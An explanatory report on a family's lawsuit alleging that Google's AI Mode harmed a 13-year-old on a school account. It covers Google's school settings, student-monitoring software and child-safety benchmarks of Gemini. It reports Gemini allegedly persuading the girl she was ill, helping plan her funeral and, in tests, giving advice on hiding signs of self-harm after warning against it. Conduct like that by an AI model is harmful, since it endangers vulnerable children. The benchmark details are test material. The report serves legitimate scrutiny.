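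That comparison is a little unfair to the schools. A filter can block a pornography site by its address without affecting anything else a student needs. To block AI Mode, a school had to know about a code in Google's web addresses or find an extension written by someone who did. "Sneaking" is a strong word for a feature that Google announced publicly. But a school could easily have missed the announcement for Workspace accounts, and the help page on age settings would not have corrected the mistake.

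Both readings can be partly right, but Google was in a much better position to prevent the problem. It could have added one switch for all schools, while each school had to find and close the gap separately. It is also hard to argue that a switch for AI Mode was technically infeasible, since Google already served a plain results page to anyone who used the code "udm=14".

The school's share of the blame depends mainly on what its staff knew. If they had seen AI Mode on students' screens by January and done nothing, the second reading would be much stronger. If they believed that turning off the Gemini app had turned off Gemini altogether, they made a mistake that Google's product names made more likely. The school's filter settings, staff emails and any requests to Google's support line should show which it was.

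## Google's new school settings and the response to them

In August 2026, five months after Emma's parents intervened, Google gave more schoolchildren access to Gemini. In November it announced that it would turn off Gemini and Search on students' school accounts until an administrator turned them on. The November plan bears more directly on Emma's case because it covers Search and would make each school decide whether its students get the AI that comes with Search.

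### August: Gemini in Classroom

In August, Google added a Gemini tab to students' view of Google Classroom. Google (2026) told administrators on August 4 that the tab would be available to students of all ages from August 10. A student can choose materials from a class and have Gemini turn them into flashcards or a practice quiz. A related service, Gemini Notebook, makes study guides and audio summaries from materials a teacher supplies.

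Press accounts disagree about who could use Gemini before August. Ortutay (2026), in *Google will cut off search access for students*, reported for the Associated Press that until then, Google had let schools turn Gemini on only for students aged 18 or older. But Torney of Common Sense Media wrote that the change affected only schools that had already given students access to the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook. If the age limit had covered every form of Gemini, no middle school could have given its students access.

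Google had different age rules for the Gemini tab in Classroom and the Gemini app. Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*, as it stood in March 2026, limited the tab to users aged 18 and over. THE Journal's *Google Brings Gemini AI to Teens in the Classroom* (2024) reported that schools could enable the app for students aged 13 and up. The Associated Press was therefore right about the tab but not about Gemini in general.

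So Emma's school could have given her the Gemini app in December 2025 but chose not to. The August change probably wouldn't have affected her either. According to Google's page on age settings, students under 18 need the app or Gemini Notebook before they can use Gemini in Classroom. Her school had blocked the app, though the public accounts don't mention Gemini Notebook.

Many schools objected that the tab was on by default unless an administrator turned it off. Torney reports that Google had announced a similar default for the autumn of 2025 but did not follow through. Google replied that it had announced the plan in June and that administrators can turn Gemini off at any time, according to Jiang (2026) in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*. Michael Martin, a high school principal in Ohio, told Jiang he had learned of the plan from a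 news story.

Jiang found that Gemini was the only AI chatbot available to K-12 students of every age. Microsoft's Copilot, by contrast, is off by default on school accounts, and administrators can turn it on only for students 13 and older.

Within weeks, the country's two largest school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, announced one-year moratoriums on students' use of generative AI. New York's covers elementary and middle schools. Los Angeles's covers every grade, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI can't be separated from Search* (2026).

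### The November announcement

In a November 3 blog post about new learning tools and school controls, Google's vice president for education announced that Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search would be off for K-12 student accounts (Phillips, *Designing responsible AI for learning*, 2026). They would stay off until "school administrators explicitly turn them on", as quoted in ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026). Google said it had surveyed administrators and teachers first, according to CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026).

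The post appeared the day after Emma's family filed suit. The two events are probably unrelated, since Google could hardly have surveyed teachers and planned a trial of new software in a day.

The early 2027 start date is best read as a target, since it is less firm than most reports suggest. Slashdot's *Google Will Turn Off Search For Schools That Reject AI* (2026), drawing on The New York Times, gives the date as early next year, but EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Put Search and Gemini Behind School Admin Controls* (2026) states that Google has not set one.

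Reports also differed on how much AI a school would have to accept. CBS News reported that schools would lose Search if they declined to enable tools such as Gemini Notebook. Ortutay was more precise in the later version, reporting that each tool has its own switch and that a school loses Search only if it opts out of AI altogether. Sunny K S (2026), in *Accept AI or Lose Search?*, likewise warns against reading the plan as requiring schools to enable every Google AI product. A school could apparently leave the Gemini app off and turn Search on, but Search would come with AI.

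Google's announcement lists Search among the tools it would disable by default. The list doesn't include AI Mode or AI Overviews by name, and AFP reported in its story on Emma's lawsuit that the AI features in Search would not be disabled by default. But both features are part of Search, so they would be turned off with it. They would come back when a school turned Search on, unless it chose the more restricted of two versions.

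*How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* (Ross, 2026) describes a choice between two versions of Search. One has AI Overviews and open-ended AI chat. The other replaces the open-ended chat with Guided Learning, a mode in which the AI guides a student through a problem step by step and is meant to withhold the finished answer. It is unclear whether the second version would keep AI Overviews. Google planned to start a small US trial of Guided Learning in Search later in November.

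### What the settings would have done for Emma

The table gives the likely result for Emma under each choice her school could have made if these settings had been in place in December 2025.

| The school's choice | Could Emma have chatted with AI in Search? | What the school gives up or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everything off | No | Students lose Google Search |
| Search on with open-ended chat, Gemini app off | Yes, much as she allegedly did | Nothing |
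| Search on with Guided Learning, Gemini app off | Only with a tutoring AI, whose handling of personal messages is unknown | Open-ended chat |
| Search and the Gemini app both on, with open-ended chat | Yes, and in the Gemini app as well | Nothing |
| Search on, with outside software that blocks its AI | No, if the software also works at home | The school must find and maintain the software |

Leaving everything off would have protected her best. Phillips said that students at schools that do this "will not have access to search" and will see a message that it is unavailable, TechSpot reports. That would be a change from the older console setting, which still left AI Overviews available in July 2026, according to Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*.

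But a school that gave up Google Search would need another search engine, and Ross points out that districts would have to check the alternatives for AI features too. If Emma's school had switched to an engine with a built-in chatbot without noticing the chatbot, she could have had the same conversations with another company's product.

The second row is closest to what Emma's school did. A school that made the same choices under the new settings, and chose the version with open-ended chat, would give a 13-year-old the same kind of access that Emma allegedly had. The improvement would be that someone had to make that decision, and an administrator turning on Search could learn that it included a chatbot, provided the console explained this clearly. Google has promised more details before the controls change, according to Sunny K S.

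Guided Learning is harder to assess. Students can type anything into a program that helps with fractions, just as they can into one that suggests songs for a funeral. Google may have built the Search version to turn away personal conversations and offer a crisis line, or it may have given an ordinary chatbot new instructions about homework. According to Torney, students could easily switch out of Guided Learning in the existing Gemini app for schools, and administrators could not stop them from using the chatbot to talk about their mental health. The Search version might make switching out harder, since it replaces open-ended chat altogether.

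A school that had already blocked two chatbots would probably have picked Guided Learning if it had read the options carefully. Emma's protection would then have depended on how the tutor answered when she told it she was depressed. Google could publish how the tutor responds to such statements before any school has to choose.

Administrators control the reported settings, and none of the settings involves parents. Emma's parents would still have relied on the school to tell them that her laptop included an AI chat feature.

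### "Deeply integrated"

Google gives a technical reason for tying the two together. "Search and AI are deeply integrated," Phillips told The New York Times. This may be true of how Google finds and ranks pages, which has relied on machine learning for years. But schools are only asking Google to leave out the summary at the top of the page and the chat feature beside it.

Los Angeles has shown that this is possible, as it now blocks both features for its students. TechSpot reports that the district removed AI Overviews without announcing it, and that a parents' group, Schools Beyond Screens LA, confirmed the change by asking parents to film their children's laptop screens. The district said it had suspended the feature temporarily to make sure what students saw was "age-appropriate and safe".

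If a district can do this from the outside, Google can presumably do it more reliably from the inside. TechSpot notes that the districts' workarounds depend on how Google lays out its results pages. Ross says the integration explains Google's stated reason but does not establish that a version without generative AI is impossible. A plain version would cost Google money to maintain, and the company may believe that search with a tutor is better for students. That belief would be a reason to offer the tutor, but it doesn't explain why a school that declines the tutor should lose ordinary search.

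Critics mostly objected to Google's power over schools. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote that Google was "using its search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI", Ortutay reports. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, made a similar accusation, and Senator Bernie Sanders called the policy extortion. An education technology critic quoted in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026) saw a business motive and asked what students would gain.

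"Coerce" is a fair word if schools have no practical substitute for Google Search, but whether they have one is debatable. According to Ross, schools that refuse would keep Google Classroom, Docs and Drive. Their students could also use another search engine. Still, Google knows the change would disrupt a district that has built its lessons around Google's products.

Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, called the plan a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage", according to Merod. Gonez argued that Google timed the announcement to follow the moratoriums in the two largest districts. The order of events fits both her theory and Google's account, which is that it made its services opt-in in response to complaints about August. Google's internal discussions could show which is right. Either way, a district with a moratorium would have to break it, find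 a workaround or give up Google Search.

Slashdot's *Parents and Teachers Decry Google Pledge To Yank Search* (2026) relays a Guardian report of criticism from parents and teachers across the country. A photograph with Associated Press' *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026) shows students, teachers and parents protesting across the street from Google's Chicago office on November 11. Three House Democrats were among the lawmakers who asked the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate whether Google was preventing schools from limiting students' access to AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Schools Lawsuit* (2026). No agency or court has found the policy unlawful.

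Google does not appear to have backed down. On December 7, Altavena (2026, *A big fight over a little box of text*) still called the policy an ultimatum and reported that software companies were competing to sell districts a way around it.

### The Texas class action

On December 1, parents from eight states sued Google in federal court in Marshall, Texas. *Parents in Eight States Sue Google to Remove Gemini From School Products* (Faisal, 2026), the most detailed account, reports that eight parents are suing for themselves and for 11 children. The defendants are Google, Alphabet and Google's AI unit, DeepMind. Four law firms and legal groups represent the families, including the EdTech Law Center, which also represents Emma.

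The parents write in the 146-page complaint that Google is "irreparably damaging" students' education and well-being for market share and profit, according to a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny. They also claim that Google essentially forces students to use its chatbot, Mion reports. No court has tested these allegations or those in Emma's case.

The parents are asking for an injunction, not money. The court order would require Google to "eliminate" access to Gemini in its education products, which they define to include Chromebooks, the Chrome browser and Search as well as the classroom software. The complaint also makes a fallback request in case the court will not order this. Quasim (2026), in *Parents sue Google over Gemini AI use in US schools*, reports demands for stronger safeguards and more parental control, which may be part of that request.

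According to the complaint, about 35 million American children use these products for school. That is roughly 70% of the nearly 50 million children in American public schools, so the figure may come from the same estimate of Google's reach that appears in earlier lawsuits. The complaint's worldwide figure, more than 150 million students, is similar to Google's own figure for Google Classroom, but Google's includes teachers, according to Ortutay.

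Emma's family must connect Gemini's replies to one child's crisis, which will require her chats and medical records, but the Texas parents do not have to show that Gemini drove any of the 11 children to self-harm. To get an injunction, they will generally have to show a continuing harm that money could not repair, which is probably why their complaint uses the word "irreparably". Because they filed a class action, they must also persuade the judge that they can represent other families in the same position.

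Google's November plan is likely to come up in Texas. The company could argue that the court need not act because schools will soon decide for themselves. The parents could answer that the plan has not taken effect, that it still ties Search to AI, and that it gives schools a decision in which they, as parents, want a say. In Emma's case, the plan raises the separate question of whether a jury may hear about safety changes a company made after an injury.

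The Texas injunction would have done more for Emma than any setting Google has announced. It would remove Gemini from Search on school accounts, so protecting her would not have depended on her school knowing that AI Mode existed. It would also take Gemini away from students who use it safely for schoolwork, and the court would have to weigh that loss if the parents prove their case.

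## How school monitoring software uncovered the plan

Emma's school had no setting to control AI Mode, but it ran third-party monitoring software that scans students' school accounts or devices and alerts staff to signs of danger. On Tuesday, March 17, 2026, the software flagged Emma's document titled "Funeral". That evening her mother found her writing a suicide note, and her father intervened.

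### Who received the warning

Every published account of that day comes from the complaint or from the family's lawyers. The accounts agree that the software raised the first alarm and that a warning then reached Emma's parents, but they differ on who passed the warning on.

| Account | Who received the software's alert | Who warned the parents |
|---|---|---|
| Press release on the EdTech Law Center's page | A former school counselor | The former counselor |
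| Bot Mutiny, from the complaint | School staff, by implication | Not stated |
| AFP | Not stated | The school |
| The New York Times, on Slashdot | Not stated | The school, in a message that Emma was in "imminent danger" |

In the lawyers' version, which is the most specific, the counselor had left the school nine months earlier but still received alerts because of a mistake in the software's settings. This is probably true, since Google could use it against the family by blaming the school. It is also compatible with the other versions. The counselor may have called the school, which then wrote to the parents. Or the counselor may have contacted the parents directly, and reporters shortened "a former counselor" to "the school".

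The counselor probably left at the end of the school year, since nine months before March 17 is mid-June, and nobody took the name off the alert list. The public accounts don't say whether any current employees were also on the list. If so, the counselor may have been the first to respond. Otherwise, Emma's safety depended on someone who no longer had any duty to read the alert. The software company's delivery records should show who received it and when.

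The same mistake had a second consequence. For nine months, someone outside the school may have been receiving confidential warnings about its students.

### What the software scans and whom it alerts

Monitoring software gets its information in two main ways. A Chrome extension can read what a student types and sees on a school laptop. With the school's permission, the software can also connect directly to the school's Google accounts and scan the files and email stored there.

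Gaggle, a company whose software scans students' accounts, uses both methods. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a civil liberties group that opposes much of this monitoring, describes Gaggle's products in a court brief. One product scans email, calendars, and the documents and images students keep in Google Drive. Another records what students type into the browser, including searches, chats and drafts they never send. Lightspeed Systems' *Managing AI in Schools* lists similar coverage for the company's own alert program, which also scans Canvas, a website where teachers post assignments.

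The software then has to identify what is dangerous. A simple filter looks for words on a list, so it can flag harmless material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation found that one school's filter had flagged math websites for the word "colon". Newer products use AI models to classify whole passages. GoGuardian's Beacon sorts its alerts into five categories for suicide and self-harm and four for threats and violence. The most urgent suicide category is "active planning". According to a GoGuardian product overview, it is the only suicide category in the cheapest version of Beacon, so a school with that version would not be alerted to a student at an earlier stage.

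A human may check the result before the school sees it. Gaggle says its trained staff review flagged material to remove false alarms. GoGuardian and a third company, Securly, offer human review as an optional extra, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Schools that buy Beacon's top version get a phone call about active planning alerts after a reviewer has looked at them.

The alert goes to staff members the school has put on an "escalation list", which only works if the school keeps it current. GoGuardian says the alert includes a time-stamped summary, recent browsing history and screenshots so that the recipient can judge the situation quickly.

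How soon staff learn of an alert also depends on the school's settings. In July 2025, GoGuardian (2025) announced that schools could pause monitoring outside school hours and that one email each morning would summarize the previous night's alerts. If Emma's school used similar settings and the software flagged her document after classes ended, staff who relied on the morning email would have learned of it on Wednesday.

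### Why the document raised an alarm

The title alone probably did not trigger the alert. Emma allegedly created the document on February 13, and the software flagged it 32 days later. A student might also write "Funeral" at the top of an essay about ancient Egypt, and people would soon stop reading alerts from a program that sent one each time. She more likely added something on or shortly before March 17 that the software identified as a plan. According to GoGuardian's *Enable Google Docs Coverage*, the company's alerts show the passage the student wrote and the part of the document it came from. A similar record from Emma's school would show what triggered the alert.

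The school's monitoring software may have sent earlier alerts that nobody acted on. The lawyers say that Google's products never issued an alert, but they have not said publicly that the school's own software sent none before March 17. An outdated list of recipients could have caused staff to miss a warning.

If the software did not flag Emma's chats, part of the reason may be that each message can look ambiguous when a program scores thousands of them one at a time, whereas a document has the eulogy, the songs and the plan in one place.

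The lack of an alert about her search for "what is a suicide note" is harder to explain. Companies have scanned students' searches for years, and this one should have stood out. The school may have used a product that reported only active planning, or Emma may have typed the question into AI Mode, which the software could not monitor.

### Whether the software could read AI Mode

Several companies were selling tools to scan students' AI chats before Emma's heavy use began. Bloomberg Law's *Monitoring Students’ AI Chats Is a Booming Business* (2025) describes sales pitches from that year, including a warning to schools that AI "can literally be deadly". But tools that could scan ChatGPT conversations did not necessarily work on AI Mode.

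When GoGuardian introduced chat scanning in July 2025, it named ChatGPT, Gemini and a chatbot called Talkie-AI as examples, but not AI Mode. Because AI Mode shares an address with ordinary Google searches, a tool that looked for Gemini's own address would have missed it. In iPad app release notes dated June 21, 2026, three months after Emma's crisis, GoGuardian (2026) added AI Mode to the services whose prompts it analyzed for signs of self-harm. The iPad app would not have run on a Chromebook.

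A fuller feature, which records both the student's messages and the AI's replies, was still "coming soon" in mid-July, according to the company's back-to-school post (GoGuardian, 2026). It launched on August 11 but did not automatically capture AI Mode. According to GoGuardian's manual as of November, schools must first change a Google setting, one that stops students from sharing the contents of pages and files with AI Mode. Without that change, the software records no AI Mode conversations. The feature labels many chats as "Concerning", "Appropriate" or "Needs Context" but does not block any, so any response is left to whoever reads the report.

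Gaggle (2026) announced earlier, on February 19, 2026, that its web filter could analyze AI Mode's pages as they loaded and block harmful material. This was six days after Emma allegedly began the document. The company presented the feature mainly as a way to stop students from using AI Mode to get around content filters. Gaggle's separate tool for recording what students type could, at least in theory, also record messages to AI Mode.

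Securly's *Enable safe, responsible AI usage in your schools* advertises monitoring and real-time alerts for two chatbots by name, Gemini and ChatGPT. Securly analyzed nearly 1.2 million student interactions with AI from December 1, 2025, to February 20, 2026, a period that covers most of Emma's time with AI Mode. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) reports that 42% of the interactions were with ChatGPT, 28% with Securly's own chatbot, 21% with Gemini and 9% with other education tools. Those shares add up to 100%, so Securly either counted AI Mode under Gemini or did not count it.

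The public accounts do not name the monitoring product Emma's school used. Some software on the market in March 2026 could probably have read her chats, but products sold as "AI monitoring" did not necessarily cover the AI in Google Search. The school may also have thought it had no AI chats to monitor, because it had blocked the two chatbots that these tools were best at reading.

### Why Google sent no alert

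The family's claim that Google alerted no adult is probably correct. Google's spokesperson mentioned no such alert in his published comments, and the hotline referral that KQED reported that spring goes to the Gemini user, not to a parent or school.

Google was in a better position than the school's software to connect Emma's searches with her "Funeral" document, because its systems produced the AI Mode replies and stored the document. In principle, a program with access to both could have detected that a child had asked for funeral songs and then pasted them into a document about her own death. But Google may not have linked Emma's searches to her school account, or it may have kept the two separate on purpose, for privacy.

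An alert from Google would have raised its own problems, because the company would have needed to scan the chats of millions of children, send sensitive reports to schools, and know whom to tell. Emma's school had not kept its list of contacts up to date. Still, the school had already chosen to use software to monitor its students for danger, and Google could have offered alerts as an option for schools like that one.

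### The missing chat histories

The lawyers also allege that Google "suppresses" students' search histories and AI transcripts so that schools and parents cannot review the conversations. They say adults with ordinary accounts can see their own histories and transcripts.

Google's documentation partly supports this but also suggests a different explanation. According to its help page on AI Mode, students have no saved search history if their school turns off the "Search and Assistant" setting. A parent who logged into a child's account would then find nothing to read. The school's choice would be the immediate cause, though Google designed the setting so that turning it off removes the record but leaves the AI available. If Emma's school had left the setting on, Google would have more to explain.

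If Google kept transcripts of Emma's chats but hid them from the account, a court can make it produce them in discovery. If it never saved them under her name, the chats may be hard to recover. The school's monitoring company might then have the best surviving copy, provided its software captured what she typed.

A visible history would have helped Emma's parents most on March 17. Her mother was already in the account and could have learned within minutes how long the crisis had lasted and what Gemini had told her daughter. It would have helped less in January, when her parents did not know she had access to a chatbot. School administrators might have spotted the problem then, but only if someone had a reason to check one seventh grader's account among hundreds.

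### How well monitoring works

The Knight First Amendment Institute, which is suing for records of how one district monitors its laptops, cites an estimate that nearly half of American K-12 students are subject to school monitoring software. There is little good evidence on whether the software prevents suicides.

Most of the numbers come from companies that sell the software. According to GoGuardian's *Proactive AI Detection for Student Well-being*, Beacon raised more than 122,000 active planning alerts in 2025, and over 7,000 of them were "escalated". Only the most expensive version of Beacon includes human review, so reviewers may never have seen most of the alerts, and the 6% that were escalated can't be taken as the share that were real. Securly (2026) reports that its review team escalated 71,000 cases and that its program monitors 13.8 million students. That is about one case for every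 194 students, if each case was a different child. Neither company says in these summaries how many of the children turned out to be in danger.

Securly's *Comprehensive wellness visibility for K-12 students* gives the boldest figure, more than 2,400 "lives saved". Confirming that an alert saved a life would require knowing what the child would have done without it. The page also includes a more concrete account from a Minnesota school district's technology director, who says that staff reached a student the same evening the software flagged a search. GoGuardian reports that 87% of surveyed Beacon users think their students and communities are safer because of it. Those users chose the product or work with it, and they see its alerts but not the crises it misses.

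*Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an independent investigation focused on a district in Vancouver, Washington, found that alerts often helped counselors reach students who might otherwise have struggled alone. It also found security risks and cases in which the software outed gay or transgender students or damaged students' trust in school staff. The district used Gaggle, which monitors about six million students in roughly 1,500 districts.

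False alarms are hard to avoid because few students are in acute danger at any one time. Suppose that 10 students in a district of 10,000 are at serious risk in a given month. Software that catches 8 of them and wrongly flags only 1 in 200 of the others would raise about 58 alarms, and 50 would be false. Making the software less sensitive would spare staff some of those 50, but it would also miss more of the 10. (These numbers are invented; the companies do not publish the real ones.)

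GoGuardian warns of "alert fatigue", in which staff receive so many alerts that they overlook critical ones. When it connected Beacon directly to Google Docs in June 2026, it promised fewer false and duplicate alerts, according to GoGuardian's *Beacon adds Google Docs API integration* (2026). This suggests scanning documents through the browser, as Beacon did at the time of Emma's crisis, had produced a noticeable number of both.

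It is even less clear how well detection works in AI chats. Securly flagged more than 24,000 of students' AI interactions, or 2%, as potentially unsafe, compared with 0.4% of their internet searches. Students may confide more in chatbots than in a search box, or the newer detector may raise more false alarms. Securly's chief executive, Tammy Wincup, told Klein that it was too early to say, since the company had spent years refining its search alerts and had only just started on AI. Some flags were clearly useful. One student had asked an AI model to help write an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts, and Securly identified the student to the district.

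The biggest gap in the evidence is how many cases the software misses. A company can count its alerts, but to count missed cases it would need to learn about every student who attempted suicide and check whether the software had flagged that student first. A better study would compare emergency visits for self-harm between districts that adopted monitoring and similar districts that had not yet adopted it.

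Emma's case would be hard to classify even in such a study. The software detected her plan in time, which shows that scanning documents can work. But it did so after more than three months of alleged heavy use and a month after she started the document, so a strict study might count the detection as late. Protecting her also took a former employee who read the message, a mother who could get into the account from far away, and a father who was close enough to step in. A school cannot learn from one rescue how many similar children the software misses, or how many it flags for a bad joke.

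### The privacy objections

In *Merrill v. Marana*, the parents of a high school student known in court as N.M. sued an Arizona school district that had suspended him for several days over a bad joke. He had typed the joke into a draft email at home one morning before classes to vent about a grade, then deleted it without sending it. Gaggle's software had apparently captured the draft already, and school officials received a screenshot. The district asked the judge to dismiss the case.

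In October 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed its brief supporting the family. The district had argued that anything a student writes with a school laptop or account counts as on-campus speech, which American schools have more power to punish. The foundation replied that such a rule would leave students no private place to write. The rule would most affect poorer children, who are more likely to have only a school computer.

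The brief also cites a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, of students whose schools monitored them. Half agreed that they did not share their true thoughts online because of the monitoring, and 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for. These results are self-reported, and schools may want some of that caution, but it could also keep a child from writing something that would bring help. If Emma had known about the monitoring, she might not have written anything for the software to find. Shahar Pasch, an education lawyer in Florida, told Fortune (2025) that students often do not realize anyone is watching.

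*Beyond the Classroom*, a post from a Northwestern University law journal, concludes that the ethical and constitutional concerns about Gaggle outweigh its benefits. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, disagrees. He has compared leaving children unmonitored online to "a digital playground without fences or recess monitors". School staff quoted by GoGuardian describe alerts that helped them reach students in time. The Marana district tells families on its website that it monitors email and files around the clock, so it can say that it does not spy in secret.

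The software picked up private writing that Emma and N.M. had each done on a school account and not sent to anyone. A rule barring schools from scanning unsent writing would have spared N.M. his suspension, but it would also have left Emma's document unread. The two cases differ more clearly in how the adults responded, since Emma was given a psychiatric evaluation while N.M. was punished.

That suggests a narrower rule that would let schools use alerts to help a student but not to discipline one. Gaggle and GoGuardian have told a US Senate investigation that they did not intend their products for discipline. Speaking to Fortune about a case that had ended with the police, Patterson said he wished the school had treated it as a "teachable moment". The companies could write that limit into their contracts with schools.

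## Tests of how Gemini responds to young people in distress

The public cannot read Gemini's replies to Emma, but several groups have tested how Gemini answers people who write like a child in trouble. The family's lawyers cite one of these tests, KORA, and say it shows that Gemini 3 Flash handled teenagers' mental health appropriately only 7% of the time. Gemini 3 got a perfect score on a different crisis test. Both results could be right, because the tests covered different kinds of danger, but neither shows how AI Mode behaved on a school account.

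### How KORA works

KORA is a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases for comparing AI models. The EdTech Law Center calls it an independent nonprofit research initiative. KORA publishes its code and test conversations, so others can repeat the tests.

According to KORA's documentation, AI models write the scenarios, play the child and grade the results, so no children take part. OpenAI's GPT-4o first writes short outlines, eight for each combination of 25 risks, three age groups and ten reasons a child might have for writing, or 6,000 in all. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, turns an outline into a detailed scenario. A Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.2, then plays the child, who sends three messages and gets three replies. Finally, GPT-5.2 grades the conversation as failing, adequate or exemplary.

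Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that KORA tested each model twice, once with no information about the user and once with an instruction saying the user was a child of a certain age. Every model did better with the instruction. Scores rose 26 points on average, but only 14 in the psychological and emotional safety category.

Using GPT-5.2 as the only judge is a weakness, because a model may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. GPT-5.2 also helped write the scenarios and ranks near the top in some categories. Such bias can't explain all the results, since Anthropic's models still outscore OpenAI's overall. The company apgard, which built a youth mental health benchmark on top of KORA, never uses a model to grade its own answers.

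KORA's documentation also does not explain how the three grades become a percentage. Its sample output has 42 conversations, of which 3 are graded failing, 25 adequate and 14 exemplary. That model would score 93% if adequate answers count as passes, 33% if only exemplary answers count, and 63% if adequate answers get half credit. KORA's related test of finished apps uses the half-credit method, scoring each conversation 0, 1 or 2, but the model benchmark may work differently.

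### Google's scores and its rivals'

Herlin's article covers 32 models from nine companies. On average, a model failed in nearly half of the scenarios. Anthropic's six models had a median score of 75%. OpenAI's median was 55%, and its best and worst models were 53 points apart. Google, xAI and Mistral scored lower, and Mistral's median was 13%.

The Gemini 3 models scored lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, which supports the lawyers' claim that Google's newer models were less safe for children. But Herlin groups the Gemini 3 models together and gives no separate score for Gemini 3 Flash.

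Google was not the only company whose scores fell with newer models, so a company can't assume that a new model is at least as safe as the old one. OpenAI's score rose almost 40 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, then fell with the next two releases. On DistressBench, Scale Labs' measure of the quality of crisis support, Muse Spark 1.3 scores 85, down from 88 for version 1.2.

Mental health was among the subjects the 32 models handled worst. They averaged 28% on it and 27% on dealing with a child's attachment to the chatbot.

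### The lawyers' three figures

The complaint cites KORA for the claim, as Bot Mutiny paraphrases it, that Gemini 3 Flash scored "33% lower on safety than its predecessor". This could mean a third lower or 33 percentage points lower. If the predecessor had scored 60%, Gemini 3 Flash would have scored 40% on the first reading and 27% on the second.

"33% lower" more likely means a third lower than 33 points lower, since that is the ordinary meaning, but the published accounts don't confirm it. Herlin also reports changes in points, including a fall of about 11 points across three releases of xAI's Grok. A 33-point fall at Google would have been three times as large, and she would probably have given the number.

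The other two figures may describe the same result. According to the complaint, Gemini 3 Flash handled teenagers' mental health appropriately 7% of the time. The lawyers' press release says it failed "dozens of metrics" on youth mental health and passed only three. KORA covers only 25 risks, so the dozens of metrics on this one subject are probably individual test conversations. Three passes in 41 to 46 conversations would round to 7%, and KORA's sample output has 42 conversations for one risk and one age group.

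If so, the 7% comes from about 40 short chats with a simulated teenager. With so few chats, a model whose true rate is anywhere from about 2% to 19% could score 7% by chance. Even 19% is well below the 28% average for all models, so the result would still be bad. Bot Mutiny says it did not independently verify the 7%.

The 7% figure may not cover suicide. KORA includes inadequate responses to suicide under a risk called "Self-Harm & Eating Disorders", and the lawyers' phrase "youth mental health mishandling" seems to refer to a separate risk. If it does, the 7% is more relevant to the claim that Gemini convinced Emma she had several disorders than to the claim that it helped plan her funeral. The self-harm score would be more useful for the funeral claim, but the lawyers' press release does not give it.

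The press release also says KORA found Gemini 3 Flash to be Google's "most dangerous AI model yet". That phrase is stronger than anything in Herlin's article, and it is strong for a ranking of test scores, since KORA warns in its app study that a low score is a sign of risk, not proof that a child came to harm.

KORA's scores also can't show what Google's executives knew before the release. Google released Gemini 3 Flash on December 17, 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Flash*, and an outside group could hardly have tested it much earlier. If Emma's heavy use began in the first half of December, an older model must have written the early replies.

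### The Gemini app for schools

On January 9, 2026, a few weeks into Emma's alleged heavy use, Common Sense Media rated the school version of the Gemini app "High" risk. Emma's school had blocked this app, so the findings are about a related product, not the one she used.

Testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) posed as students and teachers and covered 13 mental health topics in both short and long chats. (The published list has only 12. The missing topic is probably oppositional defiant disorder, which the organization's later report on Google Search includes.) The mental health section gives examples without failure rates, so it shows what the app could do but not how often it did it.

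Gemini recognized some clear signs of a crisis in brief chats but did worse when symptoms came out gradually. In one long conversation, a tester described hallucinations and secret messages in the media, and Gemini did not consistently connect these signs. When it did express concern about possible psychosis, it dropped the subject after the tester replied that nothing was wrong. It also described symptoms of ADHD as confidence and good intuition.

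In most of these failures, Gemini overlooked illness, whereas Emma's lawyers allege that it persuaded a healthy girl she was very ill. The closest match to the complaint is in a passage about medical advice, where Gemini suggested a brain tumor as a possible cause of early puberty. It might speculate about mental illness in the same way.

The assessment supports another part of the complaint more directly. Common Sense Media describes a pattern in which Gemini warned against something dangerous and then explained how to do it. In one case, it responded properly to a statement about self-harm from an under-18 account, but its next reply contained information that could have put that user in danger. In another, it warned about self-harm and then gave advice on hiding the physical signs. This is the best published evidence that a Gemini product for students could do what Emma's lawyers call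 coaching her to conceal her distress.

The Gemini app, which Emma's school had blocked, also had some useful safeguards. It told students it was a computer, refused romantic role play, and ended conversations it classified as unsafe, so the student had to start a new one. School administrators could read transcripts in Google Vault, an archive for school and business accounts.

### AI Mode on children's accounts

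Common Sense Media ran the test closest to Emma's case between May 19 and July 1, 2026, trying AI Mode and AI Overviews on accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. Its researchers wrote 652 prompts about mental health. For each feature, they picked out 214 in which the user disclosed something serious enough to need a hotline or a referral to medical care.

| Subject of the prompts | AI Mode gave a hotline or referral | AI Overviews gave a hotline or referral |
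|---|---|---|
| All 214 serious prompts | 77% | 58% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 96% | 71% if explicit, about 50% if indirect |
| Psychosis | 89% | 47% |
| Substance use | 77% | 63% |
| Eating disorders | 65% | 38% |

Common Sense Media gave AI Mode and AI Overviews its lowest rating, but AI Mode did well on suicide. It scored 96%, above the organization's 95% standard for clear disclosures. The failing grade on suicide went to AI Overviews. Google's lawyers are likely to point to AI Mode's score.

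It doesn't show that AI Mode was safe for Emma. By the lawyers' account, she brought up the subject many times. If each of 20 such messages had an independent 96% chance of getting a referral, there would be a 56% chance that at least one would not get one. A reply can also include a referral and still be harmful. Google upgraded its AI search in May, two months after Emma's chats ended, so the version Emma used may have done worse.

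The researchers also found that after a crisis message, AI Mode did not regularly hand the user over to a person or make them stop, so a child could move on to another topic in the same chat. Emma's lawyers describe a similar pattern, in which she told AI Mode about her despair and the conversations continued. Google's standalone chatbot does attempt to hand users over to a person.

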